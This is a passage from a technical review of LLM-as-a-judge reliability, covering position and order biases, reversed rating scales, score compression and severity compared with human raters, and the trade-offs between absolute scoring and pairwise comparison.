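Most of the changes were small. When reversing the list changed GPT-4o's score, the change averaged 1.2 points. Some of the changes are probably noise, but Li, Dou and colleagues didn't compare them with repeated runs of the original prompt.

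Agreement with human scores barely changed. GPT-4o's rank correlation with them was 0.57 with the original rubric and between 0.56 and 0.59 with the four altered ones. Li, Dou and colleagues still advise developers to try a reversed list or letters, which improved some judges' correlations, and to avoid shuffling. The differences behind this advice are small, and their direction varies by judge and dataset. For GPT-4o, shuffling gave a higher rank correlation than the original order on three of the four datasets. It's hard to justify any of these formats without testing it on the judge and task in question.

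A flip rate doesn't measure why the scores changed. One possibility is that the judge treats the rubric as a multiple-choice question and favours options in certain positions, as people also do. This bias is hard to detect in ordinary scores, because if a judge often picks the last description, the one for a 5, the answers may deserve that score.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, solved this problem by giving the judge each answer ten times, with the list in a different order each time. Five of the orders rotate the list 1-2-3-4-5 (the second is 2-3-4-5-1), and five rotate its reverse, so every description appears exactly twice in each position. A judge that gives an answer the same score every time will pick each position twice, whatever the score. Without position bias, each position therefore gets 20% of the choices.

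In this test of six open-weight models on four datasets, the direction of the bias depended on the model. On a set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last description 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, picking the first 28% of the time and the last 17%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B picked each close to 20% of the time.

Even so, order affected which answer scored highest. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to the same prompt by their average score over the ten orders, and again by their average over ten runs in the usual order. The top answer differed on 15–41% of prompts. For GPT-OSS-120B it differed on 21–38%, although that model had almost no position preference on average. Order may raise its scores for some answers and lower them for others, so that the shifts cancel out in the totals. Ties may also contribute, because repeated runs in one order give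 nearly the same whole number each time, while averaging over ten orders produces fractions that separate the answers.

Averaging ratings over different orders improved the correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, mostly for the judges with the strongest bias. Ten random orders worked as well as the ten balanced ones, and three balanced orders gave 70% of the benefit. Ten runs in the same order gave only 8%, so the gain mainly comes from varying the order.

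Changing the wording of the prompt was less effective. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options left the bias unchanged, and writing the rubric as prose increased it by about a fifth. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by a third.

When a judge scores one text on several criteria in a single prompt, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria and found that a criterion's position changed its average score in 58 of 60 cases. The gap between a criterion's highest- and lowest-scoring positions was typically 0.2–0.5 points on a five-point scale and reached 0.8. This resembles the order effects in batches, except that the neighbouring judgments concern the same text.

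### Which end of the scale is good

All the scales so far give higher numbers to better or more extreme items. A harder test is to reverse the scale, so that 1 is the best score and 5 is the worst. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with seven judges and five benchmarks. They kept the evaluation criteria the same and converted each reversed score back by subtracting it from 6, or from 11 on the one benchmark with a ten-point scale.

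A judge that follows the scale description gives an excellent answer a 5 on the normal five-point scale and a 1 on the reversed one, and the two scores match after conversion. If the judge ignored the description and gave a 5 both times, the second score would be converted to a 1. Such a judge's scores would match only when it gave a 3. On the ten-point scale they would never match, because conversion subtracts the score from 11, and no whole number equals 11 minus itself.

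The converted scores matched the normal ones for about 50–62% of answers on the ten-point scale and 62–85% on the five-point scales. So the judges mostly follow the description. To find out whether the numbers still have some influence, Kim and colleagues also ran the normal prompt a second time and counted how often the two runs agreed. These are the results for one benchmark, a set of summaries scored from 1 to 5:

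| Judge | Same score in two normal runs | Same score after reversal | Gap, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 3 |

Gemma-4-31B almost always gives the same scores when a run is repeated, so reversing the scale must have caused nearly all of its disagreements. GPT-5.4 would have changed many of its scores even without the reversal. The two models would look equally robust if the run had not been repeated.

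Across all benchmarks, the gap ranged from 0 to 33 points and was above zero in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. It tended to be smaller when the judge could check the text against a source (for example, when checking whether a summary's claims appear in the article) and larger for qualities such as coherence and relevance. In the toxicity results, too, the numbers mattered more on the more subjective task.

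The repeated runs also help to interpret the flip rates reported by Li, Dou and colleagues, who found that reordering or relabelling the rubric changed 17–24% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench. GPT-4o-mini changed 6% of its scores on that benchmark between identical runs. The models and prompts differ, but the comparison suggests that noise isn't the main cause of the flips for a judge of this kind. Other judges are much less repeatable, such as GPT-5-mini, which changed 19% of its scores on the same benchmark between identical runs.

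The gap shows that reversal disturbs the scores, but not that judges drift back towards the number they would give on the normal scale. That drift would make excellent answers rate worse after reversal and poor ones rate better. A judge might instead favour a particular digit, such as 4, which would make its ratings too high on one scale and too low on the other. Counting exact matches can't separate these possibilities. Kim and colleagues did rule out another explanation for GPT-4o-mini, that reversal only makes its scores noisier. Two reversed runs agreed 87% of the time, far more often than a normal and a reversed run did.

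The human experiments described earlier always kept the good end at the top, so they offer no direct counterpart.

Kim and colleagues propose scoring every answer twice, once with the normal scale and once with the scale reversed, and averaging the two scores. This improved the correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases compared with a single normal run, but any second run reduces noise. The mixed average didn't clearly beat both two normal runs and two reversed runs in any of 20 combinations of judge and benchmark. The errors from the two directions cancel fully only if they are equal and opposite, which isn't guaranteed.

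### Context effects on longer scales

When people rate items, the surrounding items affect their ratings less as the number of rating categories grows. No published experiment appears to have tested whether this also happens with language model judges. Studies of rating scales have not varied the context, and Marks and Vollberg, who did, used only one scale.

Xu and colleagues came closest to testing how the length of a scale changes context effects. They repeated their test of position bias with 2, 3, 5 and 9 score descriptions and measured the bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if a judge picks all positions equally often and 1 if it always picks the same one. For five of the six judges, the bias was smallest with three or five descriptions. For Gemma-3-27B, it was 0.17 with two, 0.07 with three, 0.11 with five and 0.22 with nine. If context effects in judges behaved like this, a longer scale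 would not protect against them. But a preference for a position in a list differs from a shift in ratings caused by other items, and a longer list also gives the judge more descriptions to tell apart.

The other results can't provide the missing evidence. Reversing the scale often caused more disagreement on the ten-point benchmark than on the five-point ones, but exact matches become rarer with more categories even if the underlying shifts are equally large. On a scale of three whole numbers, by contrast, a small shift either disappears or becomes a jump of half the scale. A fair comparison would express the shift in each judge's mean score as a share of the scale.

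## How judges' score distributions compare with those of human raters

Researchers can see how a judge ordinarily uses a scale by comparing its scores with those people give the same items. Judges often use a narrower range of scores than people do (score compression), and many are also consistently stricter or more lenient.

### Scores drawn in from both ends

Clinicians screen for cognitive impairment by asking patients to draw a clock that reads ten past eleven and scoring the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had several models score 597 such drawings, about 100 at each score given by human raters.

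GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people scored 5. It was still within one point of the human score for 92% of all drawings, so measuring agreement within one point would hide these shifts away from the ends of the scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only three of the 100 drawings that people scored 5.

Some error towards the middle is unavoidable, because a wrong score for a drawing that humans scored 0 or 5 can only lie nearer the middle. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image classifier they had trained on human-scored drawings. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of drawings and the classifier on 25.6%. However, when they plotted each system's scores against the human scores, the slope of GPT-5's line was only 0.05 lower than the classifier's.

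GPT-5's scores may also depart from people's for different reasons at the two ends of the scale. It gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings that people had scored 0, but to only 2% of those they had scored 1. So it can tell these groups apart, but a drawing has to be worse to get a 0 from GPT-5 than from people. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that people had scored 5 and to 26 of those they had scored 4.

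Zhang and colleagues argue that because GPT-5 can give a 5, the problem is a scoring tendency rather than a failure to tell the drawings apart. But if GPT-5 merely gave 5s too rarely, it should still give more of them to the best drawings. It seems either not to detect or not to weigh whatever people used to separate a 4 from a 5, unless the human scores are themselves unreliable at that boundary. Moving the cut-off for a 5 wouldn't help in either case.

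### Why a shallow slope doesn't prove compression

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares human ratings of 258 essays by learners of English with ratings from three language models and Jev, a classifier-like model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. The models rated each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. Two trained raters had already scored each essay, and the human label was the average of their scores, rounded to the nearest whole level with halves rounded up.

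Rao and Callison-Burch fitted a line to predict a judge's score from the human label. The slope ranged from 0.29 for one version of Jev to 0.44 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so when the human label was one level higher, the judge's score was on average less than half a level higher.

That looks like severe compression, but noise in the labels alone would flatten the line. Even a perfect judge looks harsh on essays that people overrated and lenient on those they underrated. For such a judge,

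slope = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of the label's error)

If the two variances are equal, the slope is 0.5 even without compression. Random noise in the judge's own scores doesn't flatten the line, because it averages out at each label.

To allow for this, Rao and Callison-Burch fitted the same line between the two human raters and got a slope of 0.50. The raters use the scale similarly on average, so this slope is below 1 only because they disagree. The judges' slopes are even lower, which suggests that noise in the labels doesn't fully explain them.

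They point out that the comparison with 0.50 understates the compression, because the judges' slopes use a label that averages two ratings and so has less noise. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, a slope of 0.50 means that the error variance of one rating equals the variance of quality. Averaging two ratings halves the error variance, so an uncompressed judge should have a slope of 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67, or slightly less because of the rounding. Relative to that slope, an essay that is really one level better gets a score only about 0.4 to 0.7 levels higher.

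Nor does a shallow slope mean that a judge uses few levels, since

slope = correlation with the labels × (spread of the judge's scores / spread of the labels)

A judge that assesses quality poorly could use the whole scale and still have a slope of 0.3. The essay judges avoided the top of the scale but not the bottom. Levels 4 and 5 made up 25% of individual human ratings and 36% of the rounded labels, but at most 4% of any judge's scores. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the lowest score, 1, in 376 of 1,548 cases, while the human raters gave it in 11 of 3,096. GPT-5 pulled its clock scores toward the middle from both ends, whereas these judges were mainly harsh, with some compression as well.

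*LLM Judges as Raters* dealt with noisy labels differently. It used four sets of school essays in English, with each essay scored by two trained raters. It grouped the essays by the first rater's score and then compared the judges' scores with the second rater's. If the first rater happened to overrate an essay, the second probably didn't, so the first rater's chance errors no longer look like compression by the judges. All 11 judges compressed their scores on two sets, but the effect was absent on another set and reversed on the last, which contained long narratives. Compression therefore depends on the material as well as the judge.

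### Two scores for fifteen essays

A judge can also cover a wide range but skip most of the values in it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam on a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nine answers a 3.5 and the other six a 7.5. Of the examiners' 45 scores, 29 lay between those two values.

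The standard deviation of Haiku's scores was about 2.0, compared with 1.5 for two of the examiners and 2.9 for the third. Haiku's spread was therefore within the human range, and checking it alone would not have revealed anything unusual.

The grading rules may explain these particular values. Graders first choose one of eight tiers and then a score within its range. The scores 3.5 and 7.5 are the midpoints of the 2 to 5 and 7 to 8 tiers. Across all 150 exam answers, Haiku also gave a few scores of 1.5 and 5.5, the midpoints of two more tiers, so it probably chose a tier and then took the middle. Other judges had the same instructions, but the three that Akarajaradwong and colleagues studied most closely each used six to eight different values for the 15 answers.

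Averaging the human scores for these answers can also mislead. Three answers reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive citation, and the rules don't specify how many points to deduct for that. One of the three got a 1, a 7 and an 8 from the examiners, and 5.5, 6 and 5.5 from the three closely studied judges. The judges look accurate when compared with the human average of 5.3, but no examiner gave the answer a middling score.

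### Severity and Rasch models

Severity is a constant strictness that lowers all of a rater's scores. When raters grade different items, averages can't reveal it, because a low average may only mean that the items were weak. Rasch models, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimate severity and quality separately. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version with four terms:

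log-odds of score k instead of k − 1 = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold for k

In this model, each item has a quality, each question asked about it has a difficulty, and each rater has a severity. Each step from a score of k − 1 to k has its own threshold. Suppose a rater with severity 0 is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4. For a rater with severity 1, the odds of a 4 instead of a 3 fall from 1 to about 0.37, and the odds of the higher score at every other step, on every item, fall by the same factor. The model can therefore estimate severity from items that several raters scored, then correct the scores of items that only one of them saw. It can estimate only differences in severity, so researchers have to choose a zero point, such as the average human rater.

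Sachdeva and Boudol applied the model to hate speech. They had nine language models answer ten questions about online comments, such as whether a comment insults or dehumanises people, and placed the language models on a scale derived from the ratings of 11,143 people. All nine found hatefulness more readily than the median person. Among a larger group of 33 language models, the more capable ones tended to find it less readily (r = 0.52).

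A single severity value didn't fully describe each model's ratings. All nine models were even more likely to label a comment "hate speech" than their overall severity predicted, but they were generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. On those last three questions, the thresholds were also out of order, so some of the five response options were never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment. The models still agreed well with one another on the violence question (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). The questions' creators had already reduced the genocide question to two options because five didn't work properly for human raters either.

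*LLM Judges as Raters* had 12 judges score the same 977 Brazilian essays, so simple averages are enough to compare their severity. The Rasch model ranked the judges in the same order. The most lenient and harshest judges were 219 points apart on the 1,000-point scale, though their scores correlated similarly with the human scores. The author registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

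Trained human raters differ far less in leniency than language model judges do. On the English essays, the two raters' averages were about 1% of the scale apart, while those of the most lenient and the harshest judge were 15–33% apart. The standard deviation among the judges was also 8 to 15 times that among the raters, so the larger gap is not just a result of comparing the extremes of 11 judges with only two people.

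### When the judge's version changes

A judge's severity can also change when its provider releases a new version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, a drop of 13% of the scale. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor did. The smallest of the five changes in the audit, from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, lowered scores by 19 points. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so changes in the hosting software may have contributed.

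The correlation with human scores rose slightly between the two Sonnet versions, from .51 to .53. A school that monitored only the correlation would have seen a small improvement and missed a 133-point fall in its students' marks that was not due to any change in their work.

A more direct check is to have both versions score the same essays. With 20 essays, this check detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change required about 100 essays.

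Human scores for a sample of essays can be used to correct a judge's severity. In the audit, subtracting each judge's average error on 100 human-scored essays reduced its typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. Rescaling the scores as well, which can counteract compression, reduced it to 154. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with the human scores on particular essays.

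The correction matters most when scores are used to pass or fail essays. With a pass mark of 600, the original Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Correcting its severity cut this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16% of all essays.

Adding one level to all of Jev's scores on Rao and Callison-Burch's essays raised its rate of exact matches with the labels from 13% to 50%, about the rate at which the two raters matched each other. Rao and Callison-Burch chose this shift on the same essays they tested it on, which inflates the result. The shift left the slope almost unchanged, because adding a constant doesn't widen the gaps between essays.

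### What the mean score recovers

Those corrections need human scores, but a judge's probabilities can recover some information without them. The table shows how often the judges that Wang and colleagues tested identified the preferred answer on RewardBench when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 9.

| Judge | No explanation: most probable score | No explanation: mean | Explanation first: most probable score | Explanation first: mean |
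| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

Almost all of the gain comes from breaking ties, which count as half right. GPT-4o ties on 17% of pairs, and the mean is right on 72% of those, so breaking the ties should add 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 points. The actual gain was 4.0 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1.

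The mean gains 4 to 9 points when the judge gives no explanation, but only 0.3 to 3.4 points when it first explains its reasoning step by step, because the explanation narrows the score distribution.

Explanations can still help, since GPT-4o's most probable score was slightly more accurate with one. Averaging the scores from several explanations might restore the lost variation, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and they tried only one explanation prompt per format. Their judges also date from 2024, and the gain may be small for newer models that reason at length before they answer.

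Liu and colleagues' JudgeMoE combines the probabilities from six small judges before turning them into a single score. It learns from human scores how much weight to give each judge on each item. Its rank correlation with human scores averaged 0.38 over ten test conditions, compared with 0.30 when all six judges had equal weight and 0.34 for the best single judge in each condition. Its lead over the best single judge became statistically clear only after six more conditions were added.

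Using the mean of a judge's score probabilities doesn't correct severity, because if the probabilities are all shifted one point too low, the mean is also one point too low. It can even increase the compression of scores towards the middle of the scale. If a judge gives an excellent answer a 0.6 probability of scoring 5 and a 0.4 probability of scoring 4, the most probable score is 5 but the mean is 4.6. Since no score is higher than 5, any uncertainty pulls the mean below it. This hardly affects which of two answers is judged better, but it can affect whether an answer reaches a pass mark close to 5.

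If a judge misses a false claim, all of its probabilities reflect that mistake, and other judges may well miss the claim too. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 84 most confident errors across seven sets of texts and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

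### Possible causes of compression

Zhang and colleagues tried to find the cause of the compression by changing GPT-5's prompt. They either added 30 example drawings with scores or removed all medical terms, in case these made its scoring cautious.

| Prompt | Correct among drawings that people scored 0 | Correct among drawings that people scored 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored examples | 41% | 52% |
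| Without medical terms | 37% | 5% |

The paper concludes that compression is intrinsic to the models, since neither change removed it. But the figures for the top of the scale range from 5% to 52% for the same model and the same drawings, which suggests that compression is not intrinsic, or at least that the prompt has a large influence.

Zhang and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that models learn to avoid extreme scores from training on human preferences, since people tend to avoid extremes too. Testing this would require comparing a model's scores before and after that training, which none of these studies did.

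Compression could also come from the model's estimate of quality. A judge that is unsure about an essay and reports its best guess should stay close to the average, much as the models that estimated lengths leaned towards the centre of the range. This kind of compression keeps errors small, and stretching the scores would increase those errors.

Part of the difference may come from the human raters. They had trained on learners' essays, so they may have used a 5 to mean excellent for a learner, while the judges' instructions described it as "native-like facility". Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar discrepancy when judges used the same three-level description of an engaging reply to score two collections of chat replies. The judges' scores averaged 0.7 to 1.0 levels below the human scores on one collection, but were at most 0.3 below on the other.

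Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that people rated each reply relative to the rest of its collection, as the range-frequency model would predict, whereas the judges saw each reply without the others. If so, the judges seem severe partly because of a context effect in the human ratings, and judges that graded replies in batches might come closer to the human scores. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't try batch grading.

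## Absolute scores and pairwise choices compared on the same answers

Supporters of pairwise comparison argue that it needs no fixed scale, so a judge's severity matters less, and that it can reveal differences too small to show in whole-number scores. *Who can we trust?* (2026) states the usual conclusion that comparisons tend to be more stable than absolute scores and to agree better with human judgments.

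### The evidence for comparison

Human raters also agree more when they compare. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had annotators judge aesthetic quality with scores and with pairwise choices. Each annotator's mean score on the 1–5 scale fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. The rankings from their scores correlated with the group's consensus at 0.71 to 0.87, and the rankings from their choices at 0.78 to 0.92.

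Pairwise choices help language model judges mainly by reducing ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* describes a test in which GPT-5 judged the same 7,000 pairs of answers in both formats. Its scores from 0 to 100 tied on 59.8% of the pairs, while its pairwise choices tied on 3.9%. The scores tied so often partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different values. On 3,662 pairs, its scores tied although the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared those answers directly, it almost always picked one, and it picked the better one 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66% when the reference scores were close and 94% when they were far apart.

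So GPT-5 could often detect differences between answers that didn't show up in its scores. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, might have revealed some of these differences without any comparison, but the experiment used only single integers. The advantage of pairwise comparison also depends on the task. With four candidates per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each candidate, after accounting for the tokens used.

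In *GenArena* (2026), Qwen3-VL 8B scored pairs of edited images from 0 to 10, and one image in each pair was known to be better. The scores tied on 23.5% of the pairs, which the paper calls "false ties", and favoured the worse image on another 18.2%.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured something different, whether judges agree about which systems are better. (A system here is a model with a particular prompt.) The measure is the reliability that a single judge would reach with unlimited questions:

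ceiling = variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from judges' disagreements about particular systems)

The ceiling was 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the set of questions, for six current judges that gave scores from 0 to 5. It was 0.99 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.00) for four judges that compared each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline. Anand mostly contrasts the pairwise result with lower ceilings for scores from a larger panel, which includes a deliberately weak judge. Pairwise comparison has only a modest advantage over the scores of the six current judges, and it was tested on only 11 systems. Judges may also agree because they all favor the same irrelevant features.

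### Answers altered only in tone

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how much irrelevant features of an answer affect judgments in each format. Four open-weight judges first stated a preference between two answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions. Another model, told not to change facts or correct mistakes, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. The study counted a flip when the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

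In a second test, each prompt contained three formatting instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. Both answers followed all three, but one had an altered tone. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting and let them call a tie.

| Judge | Flips, scores | Flips, choices | Ties between matched answers, scores | Ties between matched answers, choices |
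| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Pairwise choices flipped in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in about 9%, and the larger models did no better than the small ones. Some of the flips may be defensible, because the MT-Bench questions call for a generally good answer, and a clearer or more polite one may be better. The formatting test avoids this problem because tone has nothing to do with the number of paragraphs.

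But rounding may explain some of the ties between scores. Tripathi and colleagues describe their scores as means weighted by the probability of each score. Two such means are almost never identical, so the tie rates were presumably calculated from whole numbers. If an assertive tone raised a mean from 6.7 to 6.9, both answers would still get a 7, and tone would appear to have no effect on the judge.

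People comparing answers call ties more often than these judges do. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a typical tie rate of 11.4% between two models in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of answers, and 21.1% for closely matched models. The Arena answers still differ in quality more than the matched answers the judges compared, so the judges' tie rate of 2–7% looks too low.

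### Resistance or blindness

Frequent ties can mean that a judge ignores irrelevant features, such as an assertive tone, or that it misses real differences in quality. Testing the judge only on answers of equal quality can't show which. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would be unaffected by tone, but its scores couldn't separate good answers from bad ones.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times by scoring both answers and 50 times by choosing the better one. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, yet about 86% of the choices matched the judge's majority verdict for that pair. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can amplify weak or nonexistent preferences. But the answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left the scores little room to differ. The study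 also had no independent measure of quality, so the choices may equally have been right.

In a further condition, Tripathi and colleagues varied quality. One answer followed all three formatting instructions, while the other broke one, two or three of them and came in a plain and an assertive version. When the worse answer was plain, both scores and pairwise choices usually identified the better one. When it was assertive, choices became much less accurate if it broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scores hardly changed. This test covered only two large judges, so the result may not hold for others.

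However, a missing keyword or paragraph is easy to spot without a second answer, so the result is weak evidence about subtler qualities, such as which of two correct explanations is clearer. Another of the paper's tests suggests that scores can miss those qualities. Tripathi and colleagues ranked six models by each format and then made the answers of low-ranked models more assertive. The models climbed sharply in the pairwise ranking and less in the ranking by scores. The ranking by scores may be stable, but it is inaccurate because it places GPT-4, by most accounts the strongest of the six, among the low-ranked models, below Alpaca-13B.

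*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) had already compared the formats on two kinds of answer pairs with human verdicts. The ordinary pairs came from MT-Bench. Each deceptive pair contained one answer that followed the instruction and one that looked better but didn't. The table shows how often each format agreed with the human verdict.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, choices | Deceptive pairs, scores | Deceptive pairs, choices |
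| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

In the table, pairwise choices did better than absolute scores on ordinary pairs but worse on deceptive ones. Jeong and colleagues used plain scores for the ordinary pairs but probability-weighted means for the deceptive ones. Ties therefore lowered the scores' results only on the ordinary pairs, which probably explains part of the advantage of choices there. On the deceptive pairs, the disadvantage of choices shrinks from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may matter little for a strong judge.

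When judges choose the worse answer, their explanations suggest that they often notice its flaw but give it too little weight. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that led to a wrong choice, and 64 of them correctly described the flaw in the worse answer. People in Hsee's music dictionary study similarly gave less weight to a torn cover once they saw two dictionaries side by side.

Jeong and colleagues' remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each answer separately and then consult both analyses to choose between them. On deceptive pairs, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68% to 78%, but GPT-4o's hardly changed. On ordinary pairs, it lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

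No one appears to have repeated Tripathi and colleagues' full design on the strongest models of 2026, but two experiments resemble parts of it. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), models including Gemini 3.1 judged clips of recorded speech that differed in acoustic features such as emotional delivery. Pairwise comparisons often revealed a preference that was weak or absent in the absolute scores. In *RankJudge* (2026), judges scored good conversations and flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good ones over four points higher on average, while the three weakest judges scored them less than one point higher.

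A strong judge's absolute scores do reflect planted flaws, and its low sensitivity to tone doesn't necessarily mean that it fails to notice differences. GPT-5's many ties show that absolute scoring still misses differences between answers of similar quality. Whether the scores reflect a difference seems to depend on how large it is.

### The position of an answer in the pair

Pairwise comparison adds a context effect that separate scoring can't have. A judge may favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second.

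People do this too. In 1860 Gustav Fechner described the time-order error, in which people who compare two items one after the other misjudge the first relative to the second. For example, they often say that the second of two equal weights is heavier. One explanation is that the memory of the first item drifts towards the average of recent items, so the second seems heavier when both weights are heavy and lighter when both are light. A language model judge still has both answers in its prompt when it chooses, so a fading memory can't be the cause. But most judges can refer to the first answer while reading the second, and can't refer to the second while reading the first.

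Position bias varies widely between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges with the answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost exactly half the time, while Qwen3 8B chose one position 69% of the time. An even split can still hide many order-dependent verdicts if they favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) therefore counted the pairs in which a judge picked the same position in both orders. The share ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, which means position decided more than half of DeepSeek's verdicts.

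The direction of position bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries, consistently choosing the second position in 794 of them and the first in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position in that study, but it favoured the first in Yagubyan's experiment.

Order matters most when the judge is unsure. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, the classifier-like model that also rated the learners' essays, on 27,367 pairs in both orders. Swapping the order changed 37% of the verdicts that Jev gave a probability below 0.50, but only 1.4% of those between 0.70 and 0.85 and none above 0.95. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found the same pattern in the joint verdicts of three judges, where swapping changed 28% of the least confident verdicts and 2% of the most confident. Verdicts also change more often when people scored the two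 answers similarly. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 62% of essay pairs that people had scored equally, 73% of those one point apart and 84% of those further apart.

A simple extension of the Bradley–Terry model explains this pattern and shows what swapping the order can achieve:

log-odds of choosing the first answer = (strength of first − strength of second) + b

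Here b is the judge's preference for the first position. If b is larger than the difference in strength, position usually decides the verdict.

Suppose that A is stronger than B by 1, so that an unbiased judge would choose A 73% of the time, and that b is 2. A then wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, for an average of 61%. Swapping removes the advantage of the first position and keeps A ahead, but it halves A's lead over an even split. Averaging the log-odds instead (3 and −1) recovers the full difference of 1, but this requires the judge's probabilities. If the judge reports only its most probable verdict, A and B each win once, and the evaluator learns nothing about which is better.

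Swapping the order also doesn't fully cancel a position bias whose size depends on which answer comes first. Suppose the unbiased log-odds in favor of A are 1. If A gains 2 from being first but B gains 3, the average over the two orders is 0.5. Swapping also doesn't remove the effect of irrelevant features such as assertiveness, because an assertive answer is assertive in either position. Tripathi and colleagues combined both orders, and the choices still flipped.

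Evaluators who present a pair of answers in only one order risk large errors. Anand found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and one system won up to 25 points more often. By comparison, the median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates was 7.0 points. Only about 16% of the papers in Anand's audit controlled for order.

Letting the judge call a tie makes position bias harder to detect. Some verdicts that would have reversed when the answers were swapped become a choice in one order and a tie in the other, so an evaluator who counts only full reversals will overestimate the judge's consistency.

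### Cycles and the choice of baseline

Judges' choices can also form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for cycles in judges' choices between answers to questions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against one baseline model. GPT-4-Turbo's choices formed cycles on 4% of the questions when the three models being compared differed clearly in quality and on 8% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 21–23% in every case, only slightly better than the 25% that coin flips would produce.

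Order bias causes some of these cycles. For GPT-4-Turbo, judging each pair in both orders produced 17–44% fewer cycles than assigning the positions at random. But cycles also occurred on questions where none of its three choices depended on the order. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the order bias but increased the number of cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

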